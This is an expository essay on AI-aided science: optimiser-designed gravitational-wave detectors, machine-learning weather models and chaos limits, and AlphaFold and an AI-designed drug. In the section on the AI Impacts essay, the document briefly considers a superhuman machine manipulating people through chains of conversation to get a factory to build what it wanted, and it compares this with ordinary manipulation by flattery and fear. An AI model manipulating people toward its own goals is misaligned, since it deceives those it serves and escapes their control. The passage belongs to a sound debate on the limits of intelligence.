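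*Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025. The team's public collection, the Detector Zoo, contains 50 designs according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, but the preprint's breakdown adds up to 59. The table shows the largest sensitivity gains in the preprint for each purpose.

| Signals sought | Frequencies (hertz) | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
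|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are peak values, and the averages are lower. For exploding stars, the best design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager on average. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, where matter reaches densities that no laboratory can produce, the average gain is a factor of 4.1.

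Small gains in sensitivity matter because the volume of space within range grows much faster than sensitivity does. A wave's strain is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled, so a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can pick up the same event 4.1 times as far away. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the detector covers 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space. If such events are spread evenly through space, it would observe about 69 times as many.

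The team later lowered this figure. The abstract of the later version of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* claims a volume increase of up to 50-fold, or about 3.7 times the sensitivity by the same rule. Caltech Experimental Gravity also gives about 50 for this design, and between two and five for the all-purpose designs.

Many of the designs shine lasers into the far ends of the arms, whereas LIGO sends one beam in through the corner. The all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager would use one 152-watt laser. The design for detecting exploding stars includes mirrors that weigh only ten grams, which light can easily move. Their motion amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew that light could act as a spring between mirrors, but had not used the effect in this arrangement.

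Making a design understandable can greatly reduce its advantage. The team simplified the design for neutron-star mergers by hand, which halved its sensitivity and left it able to detect mergers in only an eighth of the original volume of space. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light says that many of the tricks in the other designs are still completely alien to the researchers.

### A three-kilometre ring and an old theory

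Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine about a design that he would have called ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the sensor. After months of work, his team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had thought of it. By the cube rule, they would have observed between a third and a half more events.

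The ring and the designs in the Zoo may not be separate discoveries. Urania's all-purpose layout also passes the signal through a three-kilometre cavity to reduce quantum noise, and Krenn and colleagues compare it to an earlier theoretical scheme. The gain of 10 to 15 per cent is over LIGO as built, so it cannot be compared directly with the gains over Voyager.

Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum-optics specialist at the University of Toronto, said that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years and had still missed what the software found. They had missed the finished design, but the underlying theory was already in print. Houbolt's plan for reaching the Moon had also appeared decades before NASA considered it. In both cases, the people who could have used the existing knowledge did not see its value.

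It also overstates how hard people had looked. Most of those thousands of experts were working to get one layout running, and a project with agreed interfaces cannot keep revising its basic plan. Adhikari had worked on the optimisation with only a handful of collaborators. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the ring shows that experts can neglect a good option for a long time, but here the neglect was probably due as much to how they divided their effort as to the limits of human thought.

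### A machine-designed experiment that people built

Nobody has built any of Urania's detectors, but physicists have built a smaller experiment that software designed. It concerns entanglement, in which two particles share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles that had never been together, which physicists had once assumed was impossible. They would start with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D, and measure B and C together, which would leave A and D entangled.

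In 2021 Mario Krenn's group began designing such experiments with a program called PyTheus. It represents an experiment as a network of points and lines, which stand for things such as beamsplitters and photon paths. The program adjusts the network until its output matches the quantum state the researchers want. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle particles that had never interacted, and it produced a simpler arrangement than Zeilinger's, based on ideas from a different branch of optics. Krenn was convinced the design must be wrong. A mathematical check showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it did.

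The Nanjing team's result is good evidence that an optimiser can find a valid design that experts would reject at a glance. It is weaker evidence for the detector designs, because the team only had to show that an effect occurs, while a new detector would have to beat an existing one despite many sources of noise.

### What the simulations leave out

The comparison between Voyager and Urania's designs is somewhat unfair, because Voyager's designers had to plan for everything that could go wrong in a real building, while Urania had to do well only on the noises in its simulator. The main results in the preprint account for quantum noise and laser fluctuations. Caltech Experimental Gravity, describing the journal version, lists quantum noise, heat in the mirror coatings and lost light. It says that ground shaking, vibration in the mirrors' suspension and noise from the alignment system are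 still missing, and that adding them may change which layouts are best.

The search has already exploited one such omission, the noise from vibrations in the mirror coatings. Several early designs used very short cavities, where the light falls on a small spot of each mirror and picks up more of this noise. When the team calculated the noise, it was unacceptably high, so they set a minimum cavity length of five metres and ran the optimisation again. The new versions still had less quantum noise than tuned Voyager, but the all-purpose design needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Some designs would also need beamsplitters with reflectivities accurate to about 0.1 per cent.

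People also had to state the goal carefully. When the simulator tested fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced useless detectors with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies tested. Researchers chose the goal, wrote the simulator, noticed this problem and interpreted the results. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light quotes Krenn as saying developing and running the algorithms took roughly two years.

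Urania is an optimiser, not a general mind, so it cannot invent a new component or question the physics in its simulator. Its designs also assume, among other things, light of one simple shape and a standard method of detection. Krenn and colleagues suggest that dropping any of these assumptions could lead to further gains, so the designs do not mark a hard limit on detectors.

The program's simplicity strengthens the case for headroom. If the gains hold up in real hardware, a fairly simple search will have found them using parts that physicists already had, under the same physical laws and with arms of the same length. A more capable mind would presumably find at least as much. But Krenn and colleagues say this kind of search needs a very large space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. The simulator is the hardest of the three to supply outside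 physics.

### Faster searches and steadier mirrors

Most work since the preprint has aimed to reduce the computation the search needs. Finesse does not calculate which direction to adjust each parameter, so Urania had to make small changes and rerun the simulator repeatedly. Krenn (2025) describes a replacement simulator that calculates these directions and runs on graphics processors. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, present a simulator of this kind, Differometor, and argue that physicists will also need new tools to understand the designs it produces.

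In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. The network proposes designs quickly, Finesse checks them, and the results become new training data. On a three-by-three grid, the method reached a set level of sensitivity in about three and a half hours, while a search using Finesse alone took 32. The test layouts were much less sensitive than LIGO, so the method has made the search faster but has not yet produced a better detector. They also found that altering a single mirror could change a design's predicted performance by up to ten orders of magnitude. This may help explain why human intuition is unreliable here, since an engineer improving a layout in small steps would probably give up on it long before reaching the narrow range of values where it works.

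In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used language models to improve the search procedure itself. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and revised the programs that choose where to start and how to proceed. The system draws on a library of 15,409 earlier designs. For each new layout, it tests 64 starting points and picks eight, the four with the best scores and four more chosen for variety. It runs each of the eight for three minutes, keeps two for longer and then spends the remaining time on one. On eight new layouts, its average loss (a score for which lower is better) was 0.204, against 0.452 for the best standard optimiser given the same time. A loss 55 per cent lower does not mean that a detector could pick up signals from 55 per cent further away. Much of the method's advantage may also come from the library, which lets each search begin where earlier ones stopped,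 much as Tongan weavers began with the techniques of earlier weavers.

*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026), by other researchers, introduces IfoScout, which combines this kind of optimisation with learning by trial and error so that it can also choose between separate options, such as which material to use.

Machine learning has already improved one part of LIGO. Motors and magnets constantly nudge the mirrors to keep them aligned, but the sensors that guide them are imperfect, so the corrections also shake the mirrors. This is a major obstacle at low frequencies. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), from Google DeepMind and its partners, reports a controller that learned by trial and error, with rewards for keeping noise low at the frequencies that matter. On the Louisiana detector, it reduced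 the noise from the most demanding alignment system to below the noise from the random push of photons. Physics World's *LIGO could observe intermediate-mass black holes using artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that quieter mirrors could help astronomers detect lower-frequency waves, such as those from intermediate-mass black holes. Researchers could test the controller without building anything because it doesn't change LIGO's layout, whereas testing one of Urania's layouts would require new optics and probably years of work.

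## Weather forecasting: a limit on what any mind can predict

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The measurements come from nearly every country, which makes forecasting one of the largest daily joint projects in the world. Forecasts keep improving, as LIGO's detector did when its engineers reduced one source of noise after another. But because the atmosphere is chaotic, even much better measurements extend forecasts only a little further ahead. Since 2023, programs that learn from past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on most standard scores. Their results have also reopened an old argument about how far ahead anyone could ever predict the weather.

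### How countries share a forecast

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to calculate a weather forecast by hand. By his own account, a six-hour forecast for two columns of air over central Europe took him most of six weeks. He calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 millibars, but it had barely changed. Meteorologists later traced the error to imbalances in his starting data. In 1922 Richardson imagined a hall where 64,000 people, each working on one small part of the globe, would calculate fast enough to keep up with the weather.

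Computers took over the calculations in the 1950s, but collecting the data still takes worldwide cooperation. Weather services release balloons from hundreds of sites at the same hours each day. Satellites, ships, buoys and airliners add readings, and countries exchange the results. A few large centres then combine the data. The best known is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which about 35 countries support.

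Even so, most of the atmosphere goes unmeasured at any moment. The centre therefore corrects its previous forecast for the present hour towards the new observations. The result, called an analysis, is its best estimate of the current weather everywhere. A physics-based model divides the air into boxes and calculates how wind, heat and moisture move between them. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud.

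Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, credit constant improvements in both the analysis and the models for 50 years of steadily longer and better forecasts. Forecasters' rule of thumb is that the range of useful forecasts grows by about a day every decade.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts uses a simplified pinball table to show how chaos defeats prediction. The table is flat and frictionless, and a ball bounces between three round discs of radius R that stand at least a distance L apart. The player knows the rules of motion perfectly but can't aim perfectly. The error grows in three steps:

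1. A ball whose path misses the centre of a disc by a distance b hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the aim is off by a small amount db, the angle is off by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, dθ is at least db/R.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by 2dθ.
3. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disc, it is off course by at least 2L × db/R.

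Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for discs of radius 2 centimetres placed 5 centimetres apart. The table starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error multiplied by | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 625 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1 mm |
| 12 | 244 million | 2.4 cm |

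After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss altogether. A player who could aim only to a thousandth of a millimetre would be unable to predict the ball's path after about six bounces. Aiming 10,000 times more precisely only doubles the number of bounces the player can predict.

AI Impacts overstates the limit when it says that the uncertainty principle forbids anyone to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, so that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. LIGO tracks 40-kilogram mirrors far more precisely than that. For a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, the formula for LIGO's standard quantum limit gives about 10⁻¹⁷ metres over a tenth of a second. An error that small would take about 22 bounces to grow larger than a disc. In practice, nobody would get close to 22, because heat makes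 the atoms in the discs vibrate by much more than 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The limit of 12 holds only if the ball can be placed no more precisely than an atom's width, but the main point survives, because aiming ten million times more precisely gained only ten bounces.

### Why weather is worse than pinball

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the classic account of chaos in 1963. For chaos of the pinball kind, a forecast stays useful for a time

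T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the user will accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Each halving of δ extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Improvement is slow, but there is no fixed date beyond which all forecasts must fail.

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have such a date, because air moves on many scales at once. An error in the forecast of a small eddy, or swirl of air, spreads to eddies twice its size, and then to larger ones. Small eddies also turn over faster than large ones. In idealised turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power of two-thirds, so errors pass through an eddy half as wide in 2^(−2/3), or 63 per cent, of the time.

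Suppose forecasters can observe everything above a certain size, and errors from smaller eddies take five days to reach the weather systems people care about. Observing eddies half that size adds 3.1 days to the forecast. The next halving adds 2.0 days, and the one after that 1.25. Since each figure is 63 per cent of the one before, the total can never exceed 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. The table compares this with ordinary chaos, in which every halving adds the same five days.

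| Number of halvings | Days of forecast, ordinary chaos | Days of forecast, many scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 30 | 12.7 |
| 11 | 60 | 13.5 |

The five-day figure is invented, and the atmosphere fits the two-thirds rule only at scales below about 400 kilometres, so the table illustrates the argument and is not an estimate. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) notes that the physicist Tim Palmer named this more severe kind of unpredictability "the real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

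Selz and Craig later described three stages in how small errors grow in the real atmosphere. The errors first grow rapidly inside storms, where rising moist air releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has every cloud in the wrong place. Waves and outflowing air then spread the errors over a wider area. Finally, the errors grow through larger and larger weather systems until they reach the scale of the planet.

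### Estimates of the limit

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the two-week figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim also point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out some of the processes that drive real weather, as he later acknowledged.

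Estimates of the doubling time have since fallen. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) puts it at two to three days, and Selz and Craig put it at about one day for errors the size of today's. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) explains that the early figure was too long because the first models were too coarse to contain the small motions in which errors grow fastest.

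The estimated limit has held up better than the doubling time. According to Vonich and Hakim, one team calculated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models twice from almost identical starts, and the two runs stayed related for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. A 2015 study extended skill to about 23 days by averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random error. Selz and Craig's experiments with ICON, a German physics-based model, levelled off at 12 to 13 days. These estimates differ partly because the researchers defined a useless forecast differently.

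Good forecasts now stay useful for nine or ten days. By a common measure, a forecast is useful if its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. If the limit is about 15 days, forecasts could gain roughly five more days, most of them through better measurements. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the real butterfly effect takes over only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, errors grow as they do in pinball, and each halving of the starting errors adds about as much forecast time as the last.

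### Learning from forty years of weather

ECMWF has run decades of archived weather observations through a single modern analysis system. The resulting record, ERA5, estimates the weather everywhere on Earth for every hour. Such a record is called a reanalysis, and it made a new kind of forecasting possible.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is a neural network that takes two maps of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. The developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 without giving it the equations of motion. Training adjusted about 37 million internal numbers to reduce the squared error of its predictions. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using each prediction as input for the next.

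Selz and Craig say that Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, was the first such model to beat ECMWF's physics-based model, though only slightly. GraphCast's developers then reported that it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but the trained model can make a ten-day forecast on one chip in under a minute. The physics-based model needs a supercomputer. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the saving in computation is orders of magnitude.

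Experts had expected forecasting from past records to be impossible. Lorenz had considered finding a past day whose weather matched today's and checking what followed. Close matches for a whole hemisphere are extremely rare, and one later estimate was that this method would need 10³⁰ years of records, while the neural networks needed about 40. The estimate was a conditional limit because it assumed that a forecaster must find a near-copy of the entire weather map. A network can instead learn how a storm behaves in one region and apply that elsewhere, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI models do so.

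The standard scores somewhat overstate how good these AI models are. A forecast scores well if it gets the large patterns right, and *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* points out that it could miss all the medium-sized structure and still score excellently. The models' forecasts are also smoother than necessary, with less detail than their grids could represent. They are poor at forecasting extremes more severe than any in their training data, which are often the events that matter most. The models have not replaced the shared system either. They were trained on a record that physics-based models and generations of observers produced, and their forecasts usually start from a conventional analysis.

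### Models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023) ran the AI model Pangu-Weather several times from almost identical starting conditions (*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). The forecasts drifted apart slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect that would have quickly separated forecasts from a physics-based model.

A 2026 study tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast, by changing their starting conditions by a thousandth of ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its analysis. In the most detailed version of ICON, a physics-based model, the same change made the energy of the differences between forecasts grow about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Some of the AI models showed no such rapid growth. If those models represented the atmosphere correctly, better measurements could extend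 forecasts indefinitely.

In other AI models, errors did grow rapidly at first, and in GraphCast they even levelled off at about 15 days. But the rapid growth came from rounding errors and other numerical noise in the graphics chips, and had little to do with rain. For two of the models, it vanished when the researchers ran the same program on an ordinary processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a separate test in which GenCast underestimated the growth of errors at the largest and smallest scales.

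Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect helps explain why the AI models forecast so well. ERA5 leaves out the smallest, fastest motions, so a network trained on it learns only their average effect on larger weather. Because the network doesn't simulate these motions, errors in them can't spread. The researchers tested this on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on everything. Only the network trained on everything reproduced the explosive growth of errors.

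Pangu-Weather, which comes in separate versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and it had no butterfly effect. The one-hour version had something resembling a butterfly effect, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one in the artificial system, because the one-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day and its errors have more chances to build up. Together, the two experiments are still good evidence that a model can forecast well without representing the process that limits forecasts. The AI models' apparent lack of a limit is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere has none.

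### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit by asking whether any starting conditions close to the official analysis would have led to a good forecast a month ahead. For each starting time in 2020, they ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting map affected the error. They then adjusted the map slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process, extending the forecast by three days at a time.

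The method worked for all 732 starting times. At ten days, the squared error fell by 86 per cent on average, making the typical error about 63 per cent smaller. In a subset of 61 cases calculated with higher precision, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The changes to the starting maps were no larger than the errors such maps usually contain.

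The search used the weather that actually followed, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting conditions exist, and say they don't know whether anyone could find those conditions in time to use them. They argue that the best explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for that long and that errors in storms affect it only weakly.

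The argument depends on whether the adjustments removed real errors in the analysis or compensated in advance for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by at most 21 per cent, at four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at the same point. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap, but much of the correction seems to have helped only GraphCast.

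Their follow-up weakened the original claim. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting maps alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather, keeping the network's original numbers fixed and adding a correction to them. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent, the same as before. One with only 1,536 cut it by 71 per cent. If a model with the wrong starting map can match the weather this well after the fact, a good match doesn't show that the starting map was right. They now say that the work raises uncertainty about their earlier reading of the 30-day result.

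In another test, which accepted changes to the starting map only when they improved both models, GraphCast's error fell by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent. These changes are more likely to be real corrections to the analysis, although both models learned from ERA5 and could share its errors.

Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models on this question, and current evidence favours them. But their limit also comes from models, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one storm slightly altered. A method that regularly made useful single forecasts three or four weeks ahead, without knowing the outcome, would show that they were wrong, but no such method exists.

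### The case for a ceiling on intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that intelligence has limits. They begin with the French mathematician Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intellect, knowing every force and the position of everything in nature, could calculate the whole future. They answer that no mind will ever have such knowledge. Every measurement has limited precision, and heat and quantum effects add further uncertainty. Chaos magnifies this uncertainty until the prediction fails, and more computing power can't supply the missing information.

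Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why a superhuman mind might do little better than people at a task. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others, such as long-range prediction of a chaotic system, have what they call a low ceiling, because even the best possible performance is poor. As in pinball, the time over which the weather can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the measurements. Heninger and Johnson guess that forecasts have improved linearly because computing power grew exponentially while the problem grew exponentially harder.

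A chaotic system can still have predictable averages. London will probably be warmer next July than in January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day that month. A superhuman mind might find many more patterns of this kind. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages shift unpredictably.

The essay's boldest suggestion is that chaos also limits how well a machine could predict people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that this chaos typically makes exact prediction fail in less than a second. If so, no machine could work out that a slight change in its tone of voice would lead, through a long chain of conversations, to a factory building what the machine wanted. That particular conclusion is reasonable because the chain would pass through many chaotic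 systems.

It is much less clear that chaos would protect people from ordinary manipulation. Heninger and Johnson admit that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects human behaviour. Con artists succeed without simulating anybody's brain, because people respond fairly predictably to flattery and fear.

### Avoiding, damping and steering chaos

The AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* includes one of the best replies to its own argument. Expert pinball players do not try to predict how a ball will bounce between the discs. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it. Commenters on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong made the same point about weather. People forecast it, but they also build roofs and drains that work in any weather. One commenter suggested that a good planner would make plans that do not require predicting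 unpredictable events.

A planner can also limit the growth of errors in a chaotic system by making frequent small corrections. In the pinball example, the error grows because nobody touches the ball for 12 bounces. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about five thousandths of a millimetre before each correction shrank it again. The machine could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely, even though it could predict only about six bounces without the nudges.

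Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used very little fuel to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, past the Moon several times and on to a comet. They made small corrections at points where the combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon would magnify the effect.

Another commenter objected that nobody can steer a system further ahead than they can predict the effects of their interventions, so they have to keep measuring and intervening. AI Impacts says that people can partly control weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments as new errors grew. That would take sensors and equipment over a large part of the globe, and other people might oppose it. A better mind would choose its interventions more skilfully, but it would still need the equipment.

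A further objection is that if chaos ruled out great achievements by a superhuman mind, it would rule out human ones too. People face the same chaos, yet they built airlines and landed on the Moon. To show that a superhuman mind could do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory does not imply that. The AI weather models learned useful regularities from records that meteorologists had studied for decades.

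Heninger and Johnson would probably accept much of this, since they write that there are undoubtedly many tasks at which a mind could do much better than humans. They show that some predictions are beyond any mind, however intelligent. Their critics show that a limit on prediction need not limit what a planner can achieve, if it can avoid the chaotic part of the problem or keep correcting its course. AI Impacts also considers a stronger claim by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superhuman mind because long-term goals depend so little on detailed prediction. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

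## Proteins and medicines: pooled data, machine prediction and the wait for experiments

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Proteins digest food, carry oxygen and copy DNA, and most medicines work by attaching to one. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, so biologists spent half a century trying to predict shapes from amino acid sequences. In 2020, a program called AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Drug development has not sped up to match. Developers can usually get the information they still lack, but often only by giving the drug to people and waiting. This differs from weather forecasting, where nobody can collect the missing information in time.

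### Half a century of shared structures

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein he had unravelled in a test tube could fold itself up again, so its amino acid sequence must contain the information needed. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, later pointed out that finding the shape by trying every possibility would take far too long. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take just three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Many proteins fold in under a second, so they do not search at random, and a program that predicts their shapes does not have to either.

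Biologists could measure the shapes of proteins, but only slowly. Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and took 22 years. He grew crystals of it, shone X-rays through them and worked out where the atoms were from the pattern of scattered rays. In 1971 researchers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of such results, with seven structures. Journals and funders later began requiring authors to deposit their structures there, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Determining one structure is commonly estimated to cost $100,000, so repeating the work would cost about $17 billion. Most contributors never worked together, but a standard file format let each laboratory add to the collection without consulting the others.

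From 1994, organisers also ran a contest every two years. They collected the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published, asked teams to predict the shapes, and scored the predictions. This gave protein folding a quick and impartial test of who was right, which most of biology lacks.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, entered a neural network trained on the archive. It predicts a structure in five steps:

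1. The program searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up. It can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a starting guide.
2. It picks out positions that change together. Suppose two amino acids touch, one with a positive charge and one with a negative charge. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless the other reverses too. If the two positions varied independently, about 50 of 100 related proteins would have matching charges there. If none do, the two positions probably touch.
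3. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it until the implied distances fit together. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.
4. It places the amino acids in space, then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
5. It gives each amino acid a confidence score.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable with an experimental result. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

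AlphaFold is good evidence that there was room to improve on what people had achieved, because many able people had worked on the problem for decades with much the same data. But it depended on structures that thousands of people had measured, because it had no rule to check its predictions against. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, needed no human games because the rules of Go determine who wins.

### What a predicted structure leaves out

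By 2026, predicting the shape of a single, stable protein is routine. AlphaFold 3 (2024) and open rivals such as Boltz-2 (2025) also predict how proteins attach to DNA, to each other and to possible drugs. They are less reliable for antibodies and for proteins that switch between shapes, and many proteins have loose stretches with no fixed shape to predict. When DeepMind first covered nearly all human proteins, in 2021, an earlier version of AlphaFold confidently predicted the positions of only 58 per cent of their amino acids. When researchers altered proteins on the computer so that a drug could no longer bind, programs of this kind often still put the drug in its old place. This suggests that the programs partly rely on memorised examples and have not fully learned the physics.

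Even a perfect protein structure would leave most of a drug developer's questions unanswered. It would not show which protein to block in a given disease, whether the liver would destroy the drug before it had any effect, or whether patients would live longer. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many fail because they do not help patients, even though they attach to the intended protein.

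### A machine-designed drug and its trials

Rentosertib has advanced further in development than almost any other drug that AI helped to design. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, created it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

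*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software chose a target by combining measurements from patients' tissue with research papers, grant applications and maps of how proteins interact. The developers had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which proteins drug companies took up afterwards. For lung scarring, the software ranked a protein called TNIK first.

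Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK with several of the processes that drive scarring, although nobody had tried blocking it to treat this disease. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls TNIK a novel target, and the trial's lead investigator has said that nobody had linked it to fibrosis before, which overstates the novelty.

A second program then designed molecules to fit TNIK, using crystal structures that laboratories had already measured. The first molecules bound the protein tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver extracts broke them down too quickly. Chemists had to make and test further versions before they had a usable drug. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review of such methods, adds that TNIK has one dominant shape, so this success is not evidence that programs can design drugs for proteins that have several shapes.

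| Stage | When | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | 2019–2021, about 18 months | None | Less scarring in mice and rats |
| Phase I | From 2022 | 78 healthy volunteers, plus a separate trial in China | Acceptable safety |
| Phase IIa | 2023–2024 | 71 patients for 12 weeks | Acceptable safety, possible benefit |
| Phase III | First dose on 9 September 2026 | 320 patients planned, for 52 weeks | None yet |

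*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, another review, compares the 18 months with a typical three to five years, while Insilico Medicine puts the typical time at two and a half to four years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that Insilico itself supplied the 18-month figure.

The Phase IIa trial, which mainly tested safety, randomly assigned patients at 22 Chinese hospitals to one of three doses or a placebo. According to the published report, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 72 to 83 per cent of patients in each drug group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

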